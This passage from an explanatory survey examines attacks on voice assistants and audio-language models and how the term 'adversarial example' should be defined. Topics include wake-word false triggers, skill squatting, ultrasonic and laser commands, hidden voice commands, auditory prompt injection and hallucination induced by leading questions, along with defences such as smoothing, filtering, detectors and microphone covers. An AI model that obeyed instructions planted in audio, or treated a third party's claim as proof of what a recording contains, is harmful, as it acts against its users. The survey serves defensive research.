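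Researchers collected 3,667 interactions with a commercial assistant, and people labelled 1,309 of them as unintentional. This was a test collection, so the proportion doesn't show how common such events are. The researchers then had a language model identify the unintentional interactions from the transcript and information about the sound and the device. When set to accept 97% of clearly recorded deliberate requests, the model identified only 25% of the unintentional ones.

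Saraswat and colleagues added a memory of earlier mistakes, which the system infers from users' reactions, such as saying "stop" or repeating a request. At the same setting, this raised the share caught to 41%. At a stricter setting, it lowered the share from 55% to 43%, although the system accepted more genuine requests. Some of the test interactions were also used to build the memory, so the results may somewhat overstate how well the system works. The correct response depends on what the user wanted, and the system often gets evidence of that only after it has acted.

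Audio-language models make this harder because the same sound can be material to work on or an instruction to follow. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes audio analysis, where the sound is data, from voice chat, where it may contain instructions, data or both. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a meeting in which a colleague says "cancel Friday's booking". The assistant should mention the cancellation in the summary but leave the booking alone, whereas it should cancel the booking if the user speaks the same words to it directly. In auditory prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a recording so that the model follows them. The paper treats this as a different problem from conventional audio adversarial examples.

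### Waking up by mistake

Schönherr and colleagues measured how often smart speakers wake without hearing their wake word. In a soundproof room, they placed 11 speakers from eight manufacturers about a metre from a loudspeaker. They played 24-hour samples of television shows, newscasts and speech datasets, and used light sensors to detect when a device lit up. They replayed each suspected trigger ten times, and two reviewers discarded cases where someone had said the wake word or a related word, such as "Alexander" for "Alexa".

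Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, played 134 hours of Netflix shows to seven smart speakers, twice in the United States and twice in Britain. The highest rate they report for one device and one show is 0.95 accidental wake-ups an hour, from an older Echo Dot with the wake word "Echo" during *Riverdale*. The table gives the first team's counts for English-language audio, with an example from each study.

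| Wake word | Accidental wake-ups, Schönherr and colleagues | One cause they found | One cause from Dubois and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cortana" | 197 | "Montana" | "lecture on" |
| "Alexa" | 99 | "a lesson" | "I messed up" |
| "Computer" | 77 | "commuter" | "nuclear accident" |
| "Amazon" | 57 | A ringing phone | "life goes on" |
| "Echo" | 43 | "Eddard" | "head coach" |
| "OK Google" or "Hey Google" | 16 | "OK, cool" | "maybe I don't like the cold" |
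| "Hey Siri" | 8 | "a city" | "I'm sorry" |

Many of these wake-ups were brief. The device first checks for the wake word on its own, then sends the sound to the company's servers for a second check. The servers repeated the error in about half of the cases, depending on the wake word, but Microsoft's servers accepted only 8 of Cortana's 197 false wake-ups.

The two studies differ in how repeatable the errors seem. Schönherr and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the triggers for Amazon and Google speakers worked in at least four of ten replays, while Dubois and colleagues found that most of theirs did not repeat reliably. Part of the difference may come from how each team counted triggers, since the first team kept only passages that woke the device again during the replays.

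A disagreement definition counts both "cocaine noodles" and "a lesson" as adversarial, even though a scriptwriter wrote "a lesson" with no thought of smart speakers. The attacker definition excludes "a lesson" because the scriptwriter intended no attack. A similarity definition also excludes it, because nobody altered a recording.

There is a kind of similarity involved, but it is to the wake word. Schönherr and colleagues measured it by counting the speech sounds that separate a phrase from the wake word:

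distance = (s·S + d·D + i·I) / N

The distance between a wake word and another phrase is the weighted number of sounds that must be substituted, deleted or inserted to turn one into the other, divided by the number of sounds in the wake word. Each type of change has its own weight. Turning "Alexa" into "a lesson" takes two changes, deleting the "k" sound and adding an "n" at the end. "Alexa" has six sounds, so with every weight set to 1, the distance is 2/6, or about 0.33.

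The team had synthetic voices read 50,000 English words to the speakers. With all weights equal, 17 of the 100 words closest to "Computer" woke the device. When the weights were fitted on other wake words and also accounted for how easily particular sounds are confused, 32 of the closest 100 did. The team used the same method to pick out phrases from transcripts of dinner parties, such as "my cereal" for "Hey Siri" and "fresh parmesan" for "Amazon". Anyone can therefore search for accidental triggers without waiting for them to turn up on television.

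### Reports of sounds that never occurred

A machine can also report words when nobody has spoken. A disagreement definition covers this error if "not speech" is one of the listener's possible answers. The error seems rare for wake words. Six hours of environmental noise activated none of the speakers that Schönherr and colleagues tested. The two exceptions, the ringing phone and a car horn that a device mistook for "Alexa", came from the television shows. But a wake-word detector detects only a few phrases, so we can infer little from these results about recognisers that can output any sentence.

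Audio-language models make a related error when they describe sounds that aren't in a recording. In *Audio Hallucination Attacks*, Seth, Kumar and colleagues (2026) played Google's Gemini 3 Pro a clip of ocean waves. The model correctly answered no when asked whether seagulls were audible, but it described them when asked how far away they seemed to be.

In their larger test, Gemini 3 Pro accepted a plausible but absent sound 22% of the time when asked directly whether it was there, and 71% of the time when the question assumed it was. The team also put a spoken remark before some clips, such as someone insisting they had heard a dog bark. With these remarks, Gemini 3 Pro accepted the absent sound in 39% of cases when asked to describe everything in the clip, and in 80% when the question assumed the sound was there. Another language model judged the answers, and its judgments matched people's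 on 92.4% of a sample of 200.

The waves clip is an ordinary recording, and whether the model gets it right depends on the question. A disagreement definition for such models therefore has to include the question q:

o(x, q) ≠ f(x, q)

The sound x can be adversarial only together with a question that brings out the error. The comparison also needs people to answer the same questions. Seth and colleagues took the correct answers from existing captions, so their results don't show how often listeners would also accept a false assumption.

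The remark about the dog is plain speech and could be transcribed perfectly. The model errs by taking someone's claim about the scene as proof of what the recording contains. As with the Whopper commercial, a system can understand the words correctly and still give them too much authority.

### Attacks that wait for the user to speak

*Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa* (Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that, unlike those so far, doesn't require the attacker to play a sound. Alexa lets other companies offer voice apps, called skills, which people open by name. If Alexa regularly mishears one name as another, an attacker can register a skill under the second name and wait for Alexa to open it by mistake.

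To find such names, Kumar and colleagues sent Alexa 11,460 recordings of 60 Americans saying 188 different words, submitting each recording 50 times. Alexa transcribed the word correctly 68.9% of the time. Many errors followed no pattern, but Alexa got 24 words wrong more than half the time, usually substituting the same wrong word for each. It never transcribed "coal" correctly, for instance, and most often returned "call".

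The team then built 27 pairs of skills and tested them with recordings from speakers whose voices they hadn't used to choose the pairs. For 25 of the pairs, Alexa opened the wrong skill at least once. A request for "Coal" opened "Call" every time, and a request for "Boil" never opened "Boyle". Some errors depended on accent. A request for "Pal" opened "Pow" 66% of the time for speakers from the Midland region of the United States, compared with 38% for speakers overall. The team did all of this in a developer environment, away from real customers.

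A real attacker would also need Amazon to accept the skill. *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?*, an analysis of 90,194 skills, found that a malicious developer could publish under any company's name and change the skill's code after approval.

Skill squatting has an attacker and a victim, but it fits the attacker definition poorly because the input is the user's own request, and the attacker designed only what happens after the error. A disagreement definition covers "coal", which people can tell from "call", whether or not anyone has registered a skill. It doesn't cover "sail" and "sale", another pair that worked, because the words sound the same and a listener who heard only the name couldn't tell which skill the user meant.

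### An accident on one day and a weapon on the next

Intent seems to be a simple way to separate attacks from errors. A line of dialogue that happens to wake an Echo is an error. If somebody extracts the same line and plays it through a neighbour's window, followed by an order to unlock the door, it becomes part of an attack, even though the sound and the machine's mistake are the same.

Dubois and colleagues warn that a commercial or a YouTube video could use such phrases deliberately without listeners suspecting it. Plain commands in advertisements have already activated devices. In 2014, an actor in an advertisement said "Xbox on" and unintentionally switched on viewers' games consoles. Three years later, Burger King did much the same thing on purpose.

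A definition can reasonably depend on intent, which matters when people assign blame and is a good reason to treat Burger King differently from the news anchor. But intent can be hard to establish even when everything else is public. Kumar and colleagues found a skill called "Cat Fax" that seemed to do the same thing as "Cat Facts" but came from a different developer. They could not tell whether anyone had chosen the name to catch misheard requests.

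It is also unclear when the intention has to arise. Schönherr and colleagues published more than 1,000 verified triggers for other researchers to use. Some were television clips, which they hadn't made but had found by searching for sounds that would fool the smart speakers. A deliberate search was enough to make Goodfellow's photograph of an apple adversarial. By that standard, a clip from *The Simpsons* could become adversarial years after its broadcast, when a researcher saved it to a dataset.

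For someone testing a device, it is more useful to know whether an error repeats than who first caused it. Suppose a clip wakes a speaker in 40% of plays, and each play is independent. The chance that it works at least once in five plays is

1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92

A clip that works one time in ten has about an 88% chance of working at least once in 20 plays. A tester can measure these rates without knowing where the clip came from, but the rates may change over time. When Dubois and colleagues replayed clips about three months after their first tests, some that had usually woken the Echo Dots rarely did.

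## Can a similarity definition be extended to cover all five signals?

The usual similarity definition clearly covers only the song with a faint addition, one of the five signals that can switch a phone to airplane mode. Researchers still rely on it, and *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) calls the small-change version "often the most intuitive and widely accepted" definition. People who want to keep it could try changing what counts as close to an original. They could allow larger changes, compare sounds by what people hear or by what the recogniser extracts, or treat two sounds as close if they mean the same thing to a listener.

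Only the last of these extensions covers the garbled noise, the ultrasound and the laser as well as the song, and it does so by becoming a disagreement definition.

### A larger limit on the norm

Suppose a recording of "turn on airplane mode" has an L2 norm of 100, and a garbled version of it is equally loud. The samples of the two are unrelated, so the distance between them is about

√(100² + 100²) ≈ 141

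To cover the noise, ε has to be at least 141. But a recording of someone asking "what time is it?" at the same volume is also about 141 from the command, because its samples are just as unrelated to the command's. If the recording is slightly quieter, with a norm of 90, the distance falls to about 135. The definition then counts it as an adversarial example even if the recogniser transcribes it perfectly, because its transcript differs from the command's.

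A noise built from text alone has no original recording, so a similarity definition would have to compare it with something else, such as silence. The distance from silence to any sound is that sound's norm. A garbled noise with a norm of 100 is therefore as far from silence as a plainly spoken command with the same norm, so any distance limit that includes the noise also includes the command.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, describe a condition that rules out such limits. Inputs with different right answers should be at least 2ε apart, or a model has to trade accuracy for robustness. With ε at 141, they would have to be at least 282 apart, but two recordings with a norm of 100 can be at most 200 apart, the distance between a waveform and its copy with every sign flipped.

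The same problem arises with images. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) reports that, for a collection of small photographs with brightness values from 0 to 255, changes of up to 8 per pixel leave a picture looking much the same, while changes of up to 32 often change which label is correct. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, then added random noise to the original photograph with the same L2 norm as the replacement. The noise was imperceptible, but no limit on that norm could allow it and forbid the pineapple. Gilmer and colleagues likewise reject raising the limit, ε, as a solution, since images at the same distance from an original can look almost identical to it or obviously different.

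A similarity definition could also require both inputs to have the same right answer. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) does this by requiring them to belong to the same true class as well as being close. This excludes the question about the time, but it also excludes the garbled noise, because the original is a spoken command and the noise isn't speech to a listener. A listener would give the same answer for silence and the noise, but the book's definition doesn't accept inputs from a "nonrelevant" class. Without that restriction, only the condition on listeners' answers, not the limit on distance, would separate the noise from the plain command.

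### Comparing the room before and after

A perceptual distance measures what people can hear, so it can allow changes that a norm would reject. *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbations for Targeted Attack in Speaker Recognition* (2020) used masking to attack a system that identifies speakers, and reported that the masked changes were harder to hear than norm-limited ones, even when the masked changes had more energy.

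The ultrasonic command has no original recording, but the quiet room a moment earlier, when the phone correctly transcribed nothing, can serve as the original. When the ultrasound starts, a person hears no difference, but the phone transcribes a command. The perceptual distance is zero and the transcript is wrong, so the ultrasound qualifies. The laser qualifies in the same way. If music is playing, it can serve as the original.

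An inaudible signal can change the air pressure in a room enormously or hardly at all. If the background noise is at 40 decibels and the ultrasound at 100, the ultrasound has a million times the power of the noise. The laser leaves the air pressure almost exactly as it was. A norm applied to that pressure would therefore exclude the ultrasound by a wide margin and admit the laser. A perceptual distance treats them alike, which makes more sense because the owner hears neither.

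Whether an ultrasound command qualifies depends on its volume, because strong ultrasound can become audible, as *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023) notes. A visible laser leaves a spot of light on the phone, so the distance has to measure only audible differences. Sound below 20 Hz, which Abdullah and colleagues mention as another possible route for inaudible attacks, would qualify for the same reason as ultrasound.

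Elsayed and colleagues object to building imperceptibility into the definition because nobody could then make an adversarial example for a person. They reject disagreement with people as a criterion for the same reason. This objection matters less for voice assistants, where the listener and the machine are different, but it means the definition can't be general.

The garbled noise fails the definition because people can hear it. A better original might be a burst of ordinary static, since the recogniser correctly reports nothing for that too. But a perceptual distance depends on whether people can tell the two sounds apart, and they probably could, since some listeners took the white-box commands for speech. Listeners in the 2015 and 2016 tests were asked for transcripts, so the results don't show how easily anyone could distinguish the commands from static.

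### Distance in the recogniser's own features

Perceptual distances are also hard to measure because they require human listeners. Fazlija and colleagues cite evidence that the standard automatic substitutes don't necessarily match human perception. A computer could calculate a distance from the recogniser's features.

Researchers have considered this question for images. *Concept-based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) lets the attacker choose how to encode two images before comparing them. The encoding can be raw pixels, features from the classifier or another network, or a human judgement. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) suggests measuring distance just before the part of a network that makes the final decision. For speech, such a distance would correctly treat a delayed tone as close to the original, at least in a recogniser that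 discards phase.

The extended similarity definition excludes hidden voice commands, whether the original is a plain recording of the command or static. Feature inversion produces a noise whose features nearly match those of the spoken command. The noise is therefore close to the plain recording, but the recogniser gives both the same transcript. The noise is not close to static, because the recogniser treats the noise as speech and static as nothing.

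Even the altered song drops out. Imagine a recogniser whose last stage produces a single number and which reports the command whenever that number is above 5. The values here are invented:

| Sound | Feature value | Transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary static | 0.5 | Nothing |
| Instrumental music | 1.0 | Nothing |
| The same music with a hidden command | 9.0 | "turn on airplane mode" |
| Garbled noise | 9.2 | "turn on airplane mode" |
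| Plain recording of the command | 9.5 | "turn on airplane mode" |

If close means within a distance of 1, the altered music is close to the plain command and far from the original music. The attack on Qwen2-Audio was designed to have this effect. A successful attack has to change the late features because the transcript depends on them. Earlier stages keep more of the waveform, so distances there would behave more like an ordinary norm and share some of its problems.

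Wang and colleagues explain that most classifiers are continuous almost everywhere in their own features, so two inputs with sufficiently close features get the same answer, except in rare cases on a boundary. In the invented recogniser, only a pair such as 4.8 and 5.2 would count as adversarial. Under a definition based on this distance, any recogniser would have almost no adversarial examples.

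Wang and colleagues' own definition uses the oracle's features instead. They call a classifier strongly robust if inputs that are close for the oracle are also close for the classifier. They don't require the reverse, that inputs close for the classifier are also close for the oracle. Hidden voice commands violate that reverse rule because they are close to speech for the machine but far from it for people. By their analysis, a classifier that misses some of the features people need, and adds none of its own, is strongly robust but can't be accurate. The same is true of a classifier that gives the same answer to everything, such as a phone that hears "turn on airplane mode" in every sound. Wang and colleagues say that such a model is useless and that a classifier also needs accuracy, but the fault behind hidden voice commands then counts as inaccuracy instead of a lack of robustness.

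A distance computed across many recognisers might match human judgements of similarity better, since *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* reports more recognisable images from ensembles of models. But Mangal and colleagues point out that if any second model judges similarity, an attacker can fool both it and the classifier.

### Sounds that mean the same to a listener

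The remaining option is to call two sounds similar if a person would give the same answer to both. Feather and colleagues made a related choice when they tested their metamers. They asked people which word they heard rather than whether a metamer sounded identical to the original, because people can tell two sounds apart by any audible difference, including ones that don't matter for recognising words.

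If "not speech" is an allowed answer, the garbled noise is similar to static and to a quiet room. For a listener in the room, the ultrasound and the laser are too. The song with the faint addition is similar to the song without it. In all four cases the recogniser handles the original correctly but then reports a command that people don't hear. The plain recording is similar to other recordings of the same words, and the recogniser gets it right.

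The verdicts are sensible, but the definition has changed. It now calls x′ adversarial if there is an original x with

o(x′) = o(x), f(x) = o(x) and f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Substituting the first two conditions into the third gives

f(x′) ≠ o(x′)

This is the disagreement definition, which uses no original and no distance. The reverse also holds in most cases. If a listener and the recogniser disagree about x′, the original can be any sound for which the listener gives the same answer and which the recogniser handles correctly.

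The exception is a word that the recogniser never gets right. Alexa failed on every recording of "coal" in Kumar and colleagues' test. If it also fails on all other recordings of the word, there is no correctly recognised recording to serve as the original, and none of these errors counts as an adversarial example. Requiring an original therefore excludes errors only on the words the recogniser handles worst, which is a poor reason to keep the requirement.

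Other formal work also suggests that closeness isn't enough to make an input adversarial. Distance is symmetric, so when two close inputs get different answers, it doesn't show which one is adversarial. *Get Global Guarantees* raises this problem by asking whether the original is an adversarial example of its neighbour, but keeps the definition based on closeness.

*Semantics and explanation* (2020) compares adversarial examples with counterfactual explanations, which explain a machine's decision by finding the smallest change to the input that would have changed the decision. The two have the same formal definition. For instance, if someone cuts the "un" from a recording of "unlock the door", the recogniser correctly transcribes it as "lock the door". The edit shows what the transcript depends on without causing a mistake.

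The error distinguishes the two. According to *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, image researchers have obtained misclassification more or less by accident and haven't clearly formalised it. The paper proposes a causal account, in which an adversarial change alters the answer in a way that violates the task's true causal structure. This requires a causal model, which is hard to provide for most tasks. A voice assistant might need only a crude one, in which the words of a command come from a person speaking to the device. Under that model, even the plain recording would be suspect, because a loudspeaker produced it.

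### Is it as hard to define similar sounds as to recognise speech?

Comparing answers works only if someone can say which sounds get the same answer. The commentary on foldl.me defines a content-preserving change as one that keeps an input inside a "perceptual equivalence class", a set of inputs that an observer who knows the task treats as the same. Specifying the allowed changes therefore requires constructing these classes, which, according to the commentary, may be no easier than working out how the observer solves the task. If so, specifying the right set of changes is as hard as building a machine that always gives the right answer.

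The commentary raises this question, and Tramèr and colleagues answer a version of it by proving that a distance aligned with the oracle would yield a perfect classifier. Conversely, a perfect classifier yields such a distance, which is 0 if the classifier gives two inputs the same label and 1 otherwise. For speech, this distance is the listener-based similarity described above, and it contains no information beyond the correct labels.

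*A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) describes a related paradox. A precise definition that let us identify adversarial examples would also be a perfect defence, because a phone could apply it to each sound and ignore the ones that met it.

These arguments rule out a formula for similarity of meaning, but they don't show that the definition is wrong, because a definition can be correct even if a computer can't apply it. People can listen to a noise and say whether it contains a command, even if nobody can write down the set of all noises that do. Wang and colleagues give a similar reply to the objection that an oracle is too hard to model. They argue that in many security tasks the oracle exists but is slow, like the virtual computer that opens a suspicious PDF, and people use a classifier because it is faster.

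The proof also concerns a distance that is correct for every pair of inputs, but researchers can identify parts of an equivalence class without solving the whole task. For example, they know that a short delay or a small change in volume doesn't change a sentence's meaning. Mangal and colleagues describe how this works for images. A rotated picture may be far from the original in pixels, but researchers can limit the angle of rotation instead. Nobody has a comparable list of simple changes that would turn static into a hidden voice command.

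### The case for keeping a small limit

Mangal and colleagues recommend proving what can be proved about changes with small norms, because nobody can specify general similarity precisely enough to prove anything about it. They describe resistance to norm-bounded changes as a minimal requirement for using a model where security matters, and they accept that other changes can also preserve meaning. They also cite findings that training against small changes can improve resistance to other kinds.

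*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* defends the limit in a similar way. A model that resists small changes may still fail against a realistic attacker, but one that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker too. A recogniser that fails the test therefore has a real weakness, even if people dispute the definition.

According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and colleagues intended the norm limit as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that solutions to it would carry over to other settings. Gilmer and colleagues found that, as of 2018, the solutions had not carried over.

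These defences support using a norm limit as a test, but none includes the claim that only small changes are adversarial. Such a test can be valuable even if it misses other kinds of attack. Using it as the definition is a problem because it excludes hidden voice commands and inaudible commands.

### Five signals under five definitions

The verdicts in this table are inferences from the definitions, not results from the literature. The norm compares recordings because the recogniser receives recordings. The other columns are based on what a person in the room would hear without knowing the command. In those columns, the recogniser makes a mistake if it reports words that nobody in the room could hear.

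| Signal | Small norm | Perceptual distance | Disagreement, without "not speech" | Disagreement, with "not speech" | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recording | No: the transcript is right | No: people hear the command | No: people and machine agree | No: people and machine agree | No: the recogniser makes no mistake |
| Song with a faint addition | Yes, if the addition is small enough | Yes, if people can't hear the addition | Yes, if the song has lyrics to transcribe | Yes: people don't hear the command | Yes: someone designed the addition to cause an error |
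| Garbled noise | No: the change is as large as a new sentence | No: people hear the noise | No: people have no transcript to compare | Yes: people hear no speech | Yes: someone designed the noise to pass for speech |
| Ultrasound | No: near-silence becomes speech in the recording | Yes: the room sounds the same | No: silence has no transcript | Yes: people hear nothing | Yes: someone designed it to put words into a silent room |
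| Laser | No: near-silence becomes speech in the recording | Yes: the room sounds the same | No: silence has no transcript | Yes: people hear nothing | Yes: someone designed it to put words into a silent room |

The answers for ultrasound and the laser depend on treating the room as the input. If the input is the microphone's recording, every "yes" in those two rows becomes a "no".

The definitions in the last two columns classify all five signals the same way, but they classify accidental triggers and failed attacks in opposite ways. If following a stranger's command counts as a machine error, as it might for the Burger King commercial, the attacker definition also covers the plain recording, which none of the other four definitions covers.

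## What each definition leads a defender to test and protect

How engineers test whether a phone is safe from attack depends on the definition they use. Under a similarity definition, they would alter ordinary recordings slightly and count how often the transcript changes. Under a disagreement definition, they would look for sounds that trigger commands on the phone but that listeners don't understand. Under the attacker definition, they would ask someone to try to switch the phone to airplane mode without permission, by any method, and count the successes. A phone can pass one of these tests and fail the others, and a defence built for one may not help with another.

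### Making small changes harmless

A common defence for image classifiers is adversarial training, in which engineers attack their own model during training and teach it the right answer for each altered input. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj (2021) explain that speech researchers had made little use of this method because it needs many strong attacks, which take much longer to compute for speech than for images. One earlier team had instead trained a recogniser on the quick single-step attack, but this gives much weaker protection.

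Olivier and Raj used randomised smoothing, which doesn't require any attacks. For an image, the system classifies many copies, each with different random noise added, and returns the most common answer. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's change δ, the noisy versions of the original image x and the altered image x + δ are statistically almost the same, so δ is unlikely to change the answer.

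Voting on whole sentences is hard because 100 noisy copies of one recording typically gave 100 different transcripts, so the team voted word by word. If three copies produce "unlock a front door", "unlock the fund door" and "unlock the front floor", the most common word in each position gives "unlock the front door". The team also trained their recogniser, DeepSpeech2, on noisy speech so that the added noise would cause fewer errors.

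They then attacked it with Carlini and Wagner's method, adapted to take the defence into account. These results are for 100 recordings:

| Version of DeepSpeech2 | Wrong words without an attack | Level of the attacker's change |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 8% | 27 dB below the speech |
| MP3 compression | 9% | 16 dB below |
| Smoothing with less noise | 11% | 14 dB below |
| Smoothing with more noise | 14% | 8 dB below |

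The attack had no limit on loudness, so it still made the defended recognisers output nearly all of the target words. But the change needed about 16% of the speech's power with the strongest defence, compared with 0.2% with none. The defences may reduce accuracy less than the table indicates. On the full test set, the recogniser got 9.7% of words wrong with no defence, 9% with smoothing that used less noise, and 12% with smoothing that used more.

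Smoothing also comes with a guarantee. Suppose that, with noise added, the transcript stays within some chosen error rate of a sentence with probability p, where p is more than a half. Then it will still do so more than half the time after any change whose L2 norm is below

R = σ · z(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each sample, and z(p) is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed value stays below with probability p, about 1.28 when p is 0.9. One second of noise has 16,000 samples and a norm of about σ√16,000, or 126σ, so R is about a hundredth of the noise's norm, or 40 decibels below it. In the stronger version, the noise was usually 7 to 11 decibels below the speech. The guarantee would therefore cover changes no louder than about 50 decibels below the speech, while the attack needed louder changes, 27 decibels below the speech, even without a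 defence.

So the proof guarantees much less than the experiment suggests the defence can do. Applying the proof to a single recording also takes thousands of runs to estimate p. Olivier and Raj call this an open problem for large recognisers.

*Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) adds that such a guarantee applies only to the kind of data that received the noise, either the waveform or the features. The two guarantees differ because the size of a change depends on where it is measured. If a recogniser discards phase, for example, flipping the sign of every sample changes the waveform greatly but leaves the features unchanged.

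### Removing what people can't hear

Making a recogniser ignore whatever people can't hear is one way to bring it closer to human hearing. The researchers behind *Dompteur*, named after the French word for a tamer, accept that attackers will always find some way to fool a recogniser, but want every working attack to be audible. Their version of Kaldi calculates the hearing threshold for each moment and frequency of a recording, as Schönherr and colleagues did to hide their attacks, and deletes everything at or below it. A component of level S survives only if

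S > H + margin

where H is the hearing threshold and the margin makes the filter stricter. The system also drops frequencies below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz, where speech has little useful content. The team then trained the recogniser from scratch on filtered speech.

Ordinary Kaldi relies on sound that people can't hear. Its share of wrong words rose from 5.9% to 8.7% when that sound was filtered out of the recordings. The retrained system got 6.1% of words wrong with no margin and 7.8% with a margin of 14 decibels.

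The team gave the attacker full knowledge of the system, including the filter. The attacker had to alter 50 recordings so that each was transcribed as "send secret financial report". The signal-to-noise ratios are averages over the successful attacks, with the original speech as the signal and the attacker's change as the noise.

| System | Attacks that worked | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
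| Ordinary Kaldi, change hidden below the hearing threshold | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Ordinary Kaldi, change not hidden | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Filter with no margin | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Filter with a 6 dB margin | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Filter with a 12 dB margin | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Filter with a 14 dB margin | 0 of 50 | – |

With no margin, the filter stopped none of the attacks, though it made them somewhat noisier. With a 12-decibel margin, only two attacks worked, and in both the change was much louder than the speech. The results in the last row don't prove that the strictest filter is safe, because attacks using other recordings or target sentences might still work. In a listening test with 355 people, the attacks on the filtered systems sounded clearly worse than those on ordinary Kaldi.

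However, an audible attack can still be unintelligible. If the recogniser transcribes a loud crackle as "send secret financial report" and people hear only the crackle, the recogniser and the listeners still disagree. The filter therefore fits a similarity definition based on perceptual distance better than a disagreement definition. *Dompteur* describes the filter as a first step towards a recogniser that can be fooled only by changes so large that listeners hear the attacker's words too.

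The filter should do little against garbled noise, most of which is well above the hearing threshold. It also acts too late to stop ultrasonic commands, because the microphone has already converted them to audible frequencies.

### Detecting noise that passes for speech

A disagreement definition that includes "not speech" as a possible answer suggests a different defence: teaching the machine to give that answer. Carlini and colleagues built a detector that runs alongside the recogniser and discards any command that seems to come from a machine rather than a person. They trained a simple statistical classifier on ordinary recorded sentences and on garbled versions made by feature inversion, both mixed with background noise.

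The detector caught 99.8% of the garbled commands, the kind it was trained on, and wrongly rejected 0.2% of the ordinary ones. When the team tested it on 51 white-box commands, which were not in its training data, it caught 69.3%. It handled unfamiliar human speech better, rejecting only 0.8% of 569 recordings of people with different accents.

Hidden commands are presumably rare, so even with a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, most alarms would probably be false. If one command in 10,000 is hidden, the detector will catch it almost every time but will also reject about 20 genuine ones. This is tolerable if the owner only has to repeat a request, but it would be a poor basis for warning people that they are under attack.

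The larger uncertainty is how the detector would perform against an attacker who knew about it. Olivier and Raj attacked their own defence with full knowledge of how it worked, as did the *Dompteur* team. Carlini and colleagues didn't, and they warn that someone might design commands to get past the detector, perhaps by keeping more of the characteristics of normal speech. They expect attackers to keep an advantage as long as people and machines process speech differently.

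### Checking how the signal arrived

A defender who treats the whole phone as the system under attack can look for signs that a command didn't arrive as an ordinary voice. Some detectors look for the traces that a microphone's distortion leaves in an ultrasonic command. According to *EarArray* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2021), these traces vary between devices, and a skilled attacker can remove them. The paper's method instead compares a command's loudness at several microphones.

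Their method depends on wavelength. A 500 Hz sound has a wavelength of about 69 centimetres, so it bends easily around a smart speaker 10 centimetres wide and reaches every side at nearly the same strength. At 25 kHz the wavelength is only 1.4 centimetres, so the speaker casts an acoustic shadow, and the microphones facing the source pick up a much stronger signal than those behind. As with losses over distance, the difference in decibels between the microphones doubles in the recordings.

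Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on these differences, and it separated ultrasonic commands from spoken ones with 99% accuracy. They had to build their own devices because they couldn't record from all the microphones at once on commercial ones. Their model of a smart speaker had four of its five microphones around the sides, whereas the commercial smart speakers they surveyed had them all on top, where the shadow would probably be weaker. Their model of a phone, which had three microphones, did nearly as well as their speaker, with over 96.8% accuracy.

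They also tried to evade the method. Hiding the source behind an object or placing the device near a wall made little difference. Two ultrasonic sources at equal distances on opposite sides worked better, because each filled in the other's shadow, but the classifier still caught 85.7% of those attacks. They argue that the same comparison would expose a laser aimed at one microphone, but they didn't test this. The coordinated beams that Shi and colleagues later used might defeat this comparison by reaching several microphones at once.

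*MetaGuardian* (Ning, Wang and Tang, 2025) tries to stop the signal before it reaches the microphone. It uses a small 3D-printed resin cover that fits over the microphone opening and needs no power or software. Three small cavities inside the cover absorb sound between 16 and 40 kHz, the usual range of ultrasonic attacks. The resin is opaque, so it also blocks laser light.

A coiled channel in the cover deals with songs and other altered recordings. Its path is 28.5 millimetres long, and it resonates at a frequency of

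343 / (4 × 0.0285) ≈ 3,000 Hz

where 343 is the speed of sound in metres per second. The channel strongly amplifies sound between 2,000 and 4,000 Hz. Ning and colleagues say that attackers usually hide their changes in this range, which carries only about a tenth of the information in speech. Amplifying it should therefore spoil the change but leave ordinary speech understandable.

They tried three ultrasonic attacks on nine phones and smart speakers, and five attacks with adversarial audio, including *CommanderSong* and *Devil's Whisper*, on the devices each could target. At the distances where these attacks normally work, the cover stopped all of them. At closer range, it stopped more than 93% of the ultrasonic attempts and more than 97% of the others. The devices also understood every ordinary command from synthetic voices and 20 volunteers. For the laser, the team measured only whether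 light got through the cover, and none did.

The results for altered audio are the least certain, because the team reproduced published attacks that other researchers had designed for uncovered microphones. An attacker who can optimise a song for the echoes of many rooms could try to optimise it for the cover too, especially as the cover's printing files are public. Ning and colleagues concede that the fixed frequency bands make the cover ineffective against attackers who adapt.

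### Asking the owner

The attacker definition, combined with a threat model, also allows defences that don't analyse the sound. A phone that beeps, vibrates or flashes whenever it accepts a command gives its owner a chance to object, however the command arrived. An attacker might try to cancel the beep by playing the same tone with its peaks and troughs reversed. Carlini and colleagues modelled this under conditions that greatly favoured the attacker and found it nearly impossible. More ordinary problems are that people learn to ignore notifications and may not be home to notice them.

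The phone can instead wait for a spoken confirmation. A fixed reply such as "yes" adds little security, because the attacker can hide the "yes" as well. An unpredictable challenge is better, such as asking the speaker to repeat two random digits. An attacker who can't hear the digits has a one in 100 chance of guessing them, but one who can hear them could have a computer transcribe them and generate the reply.

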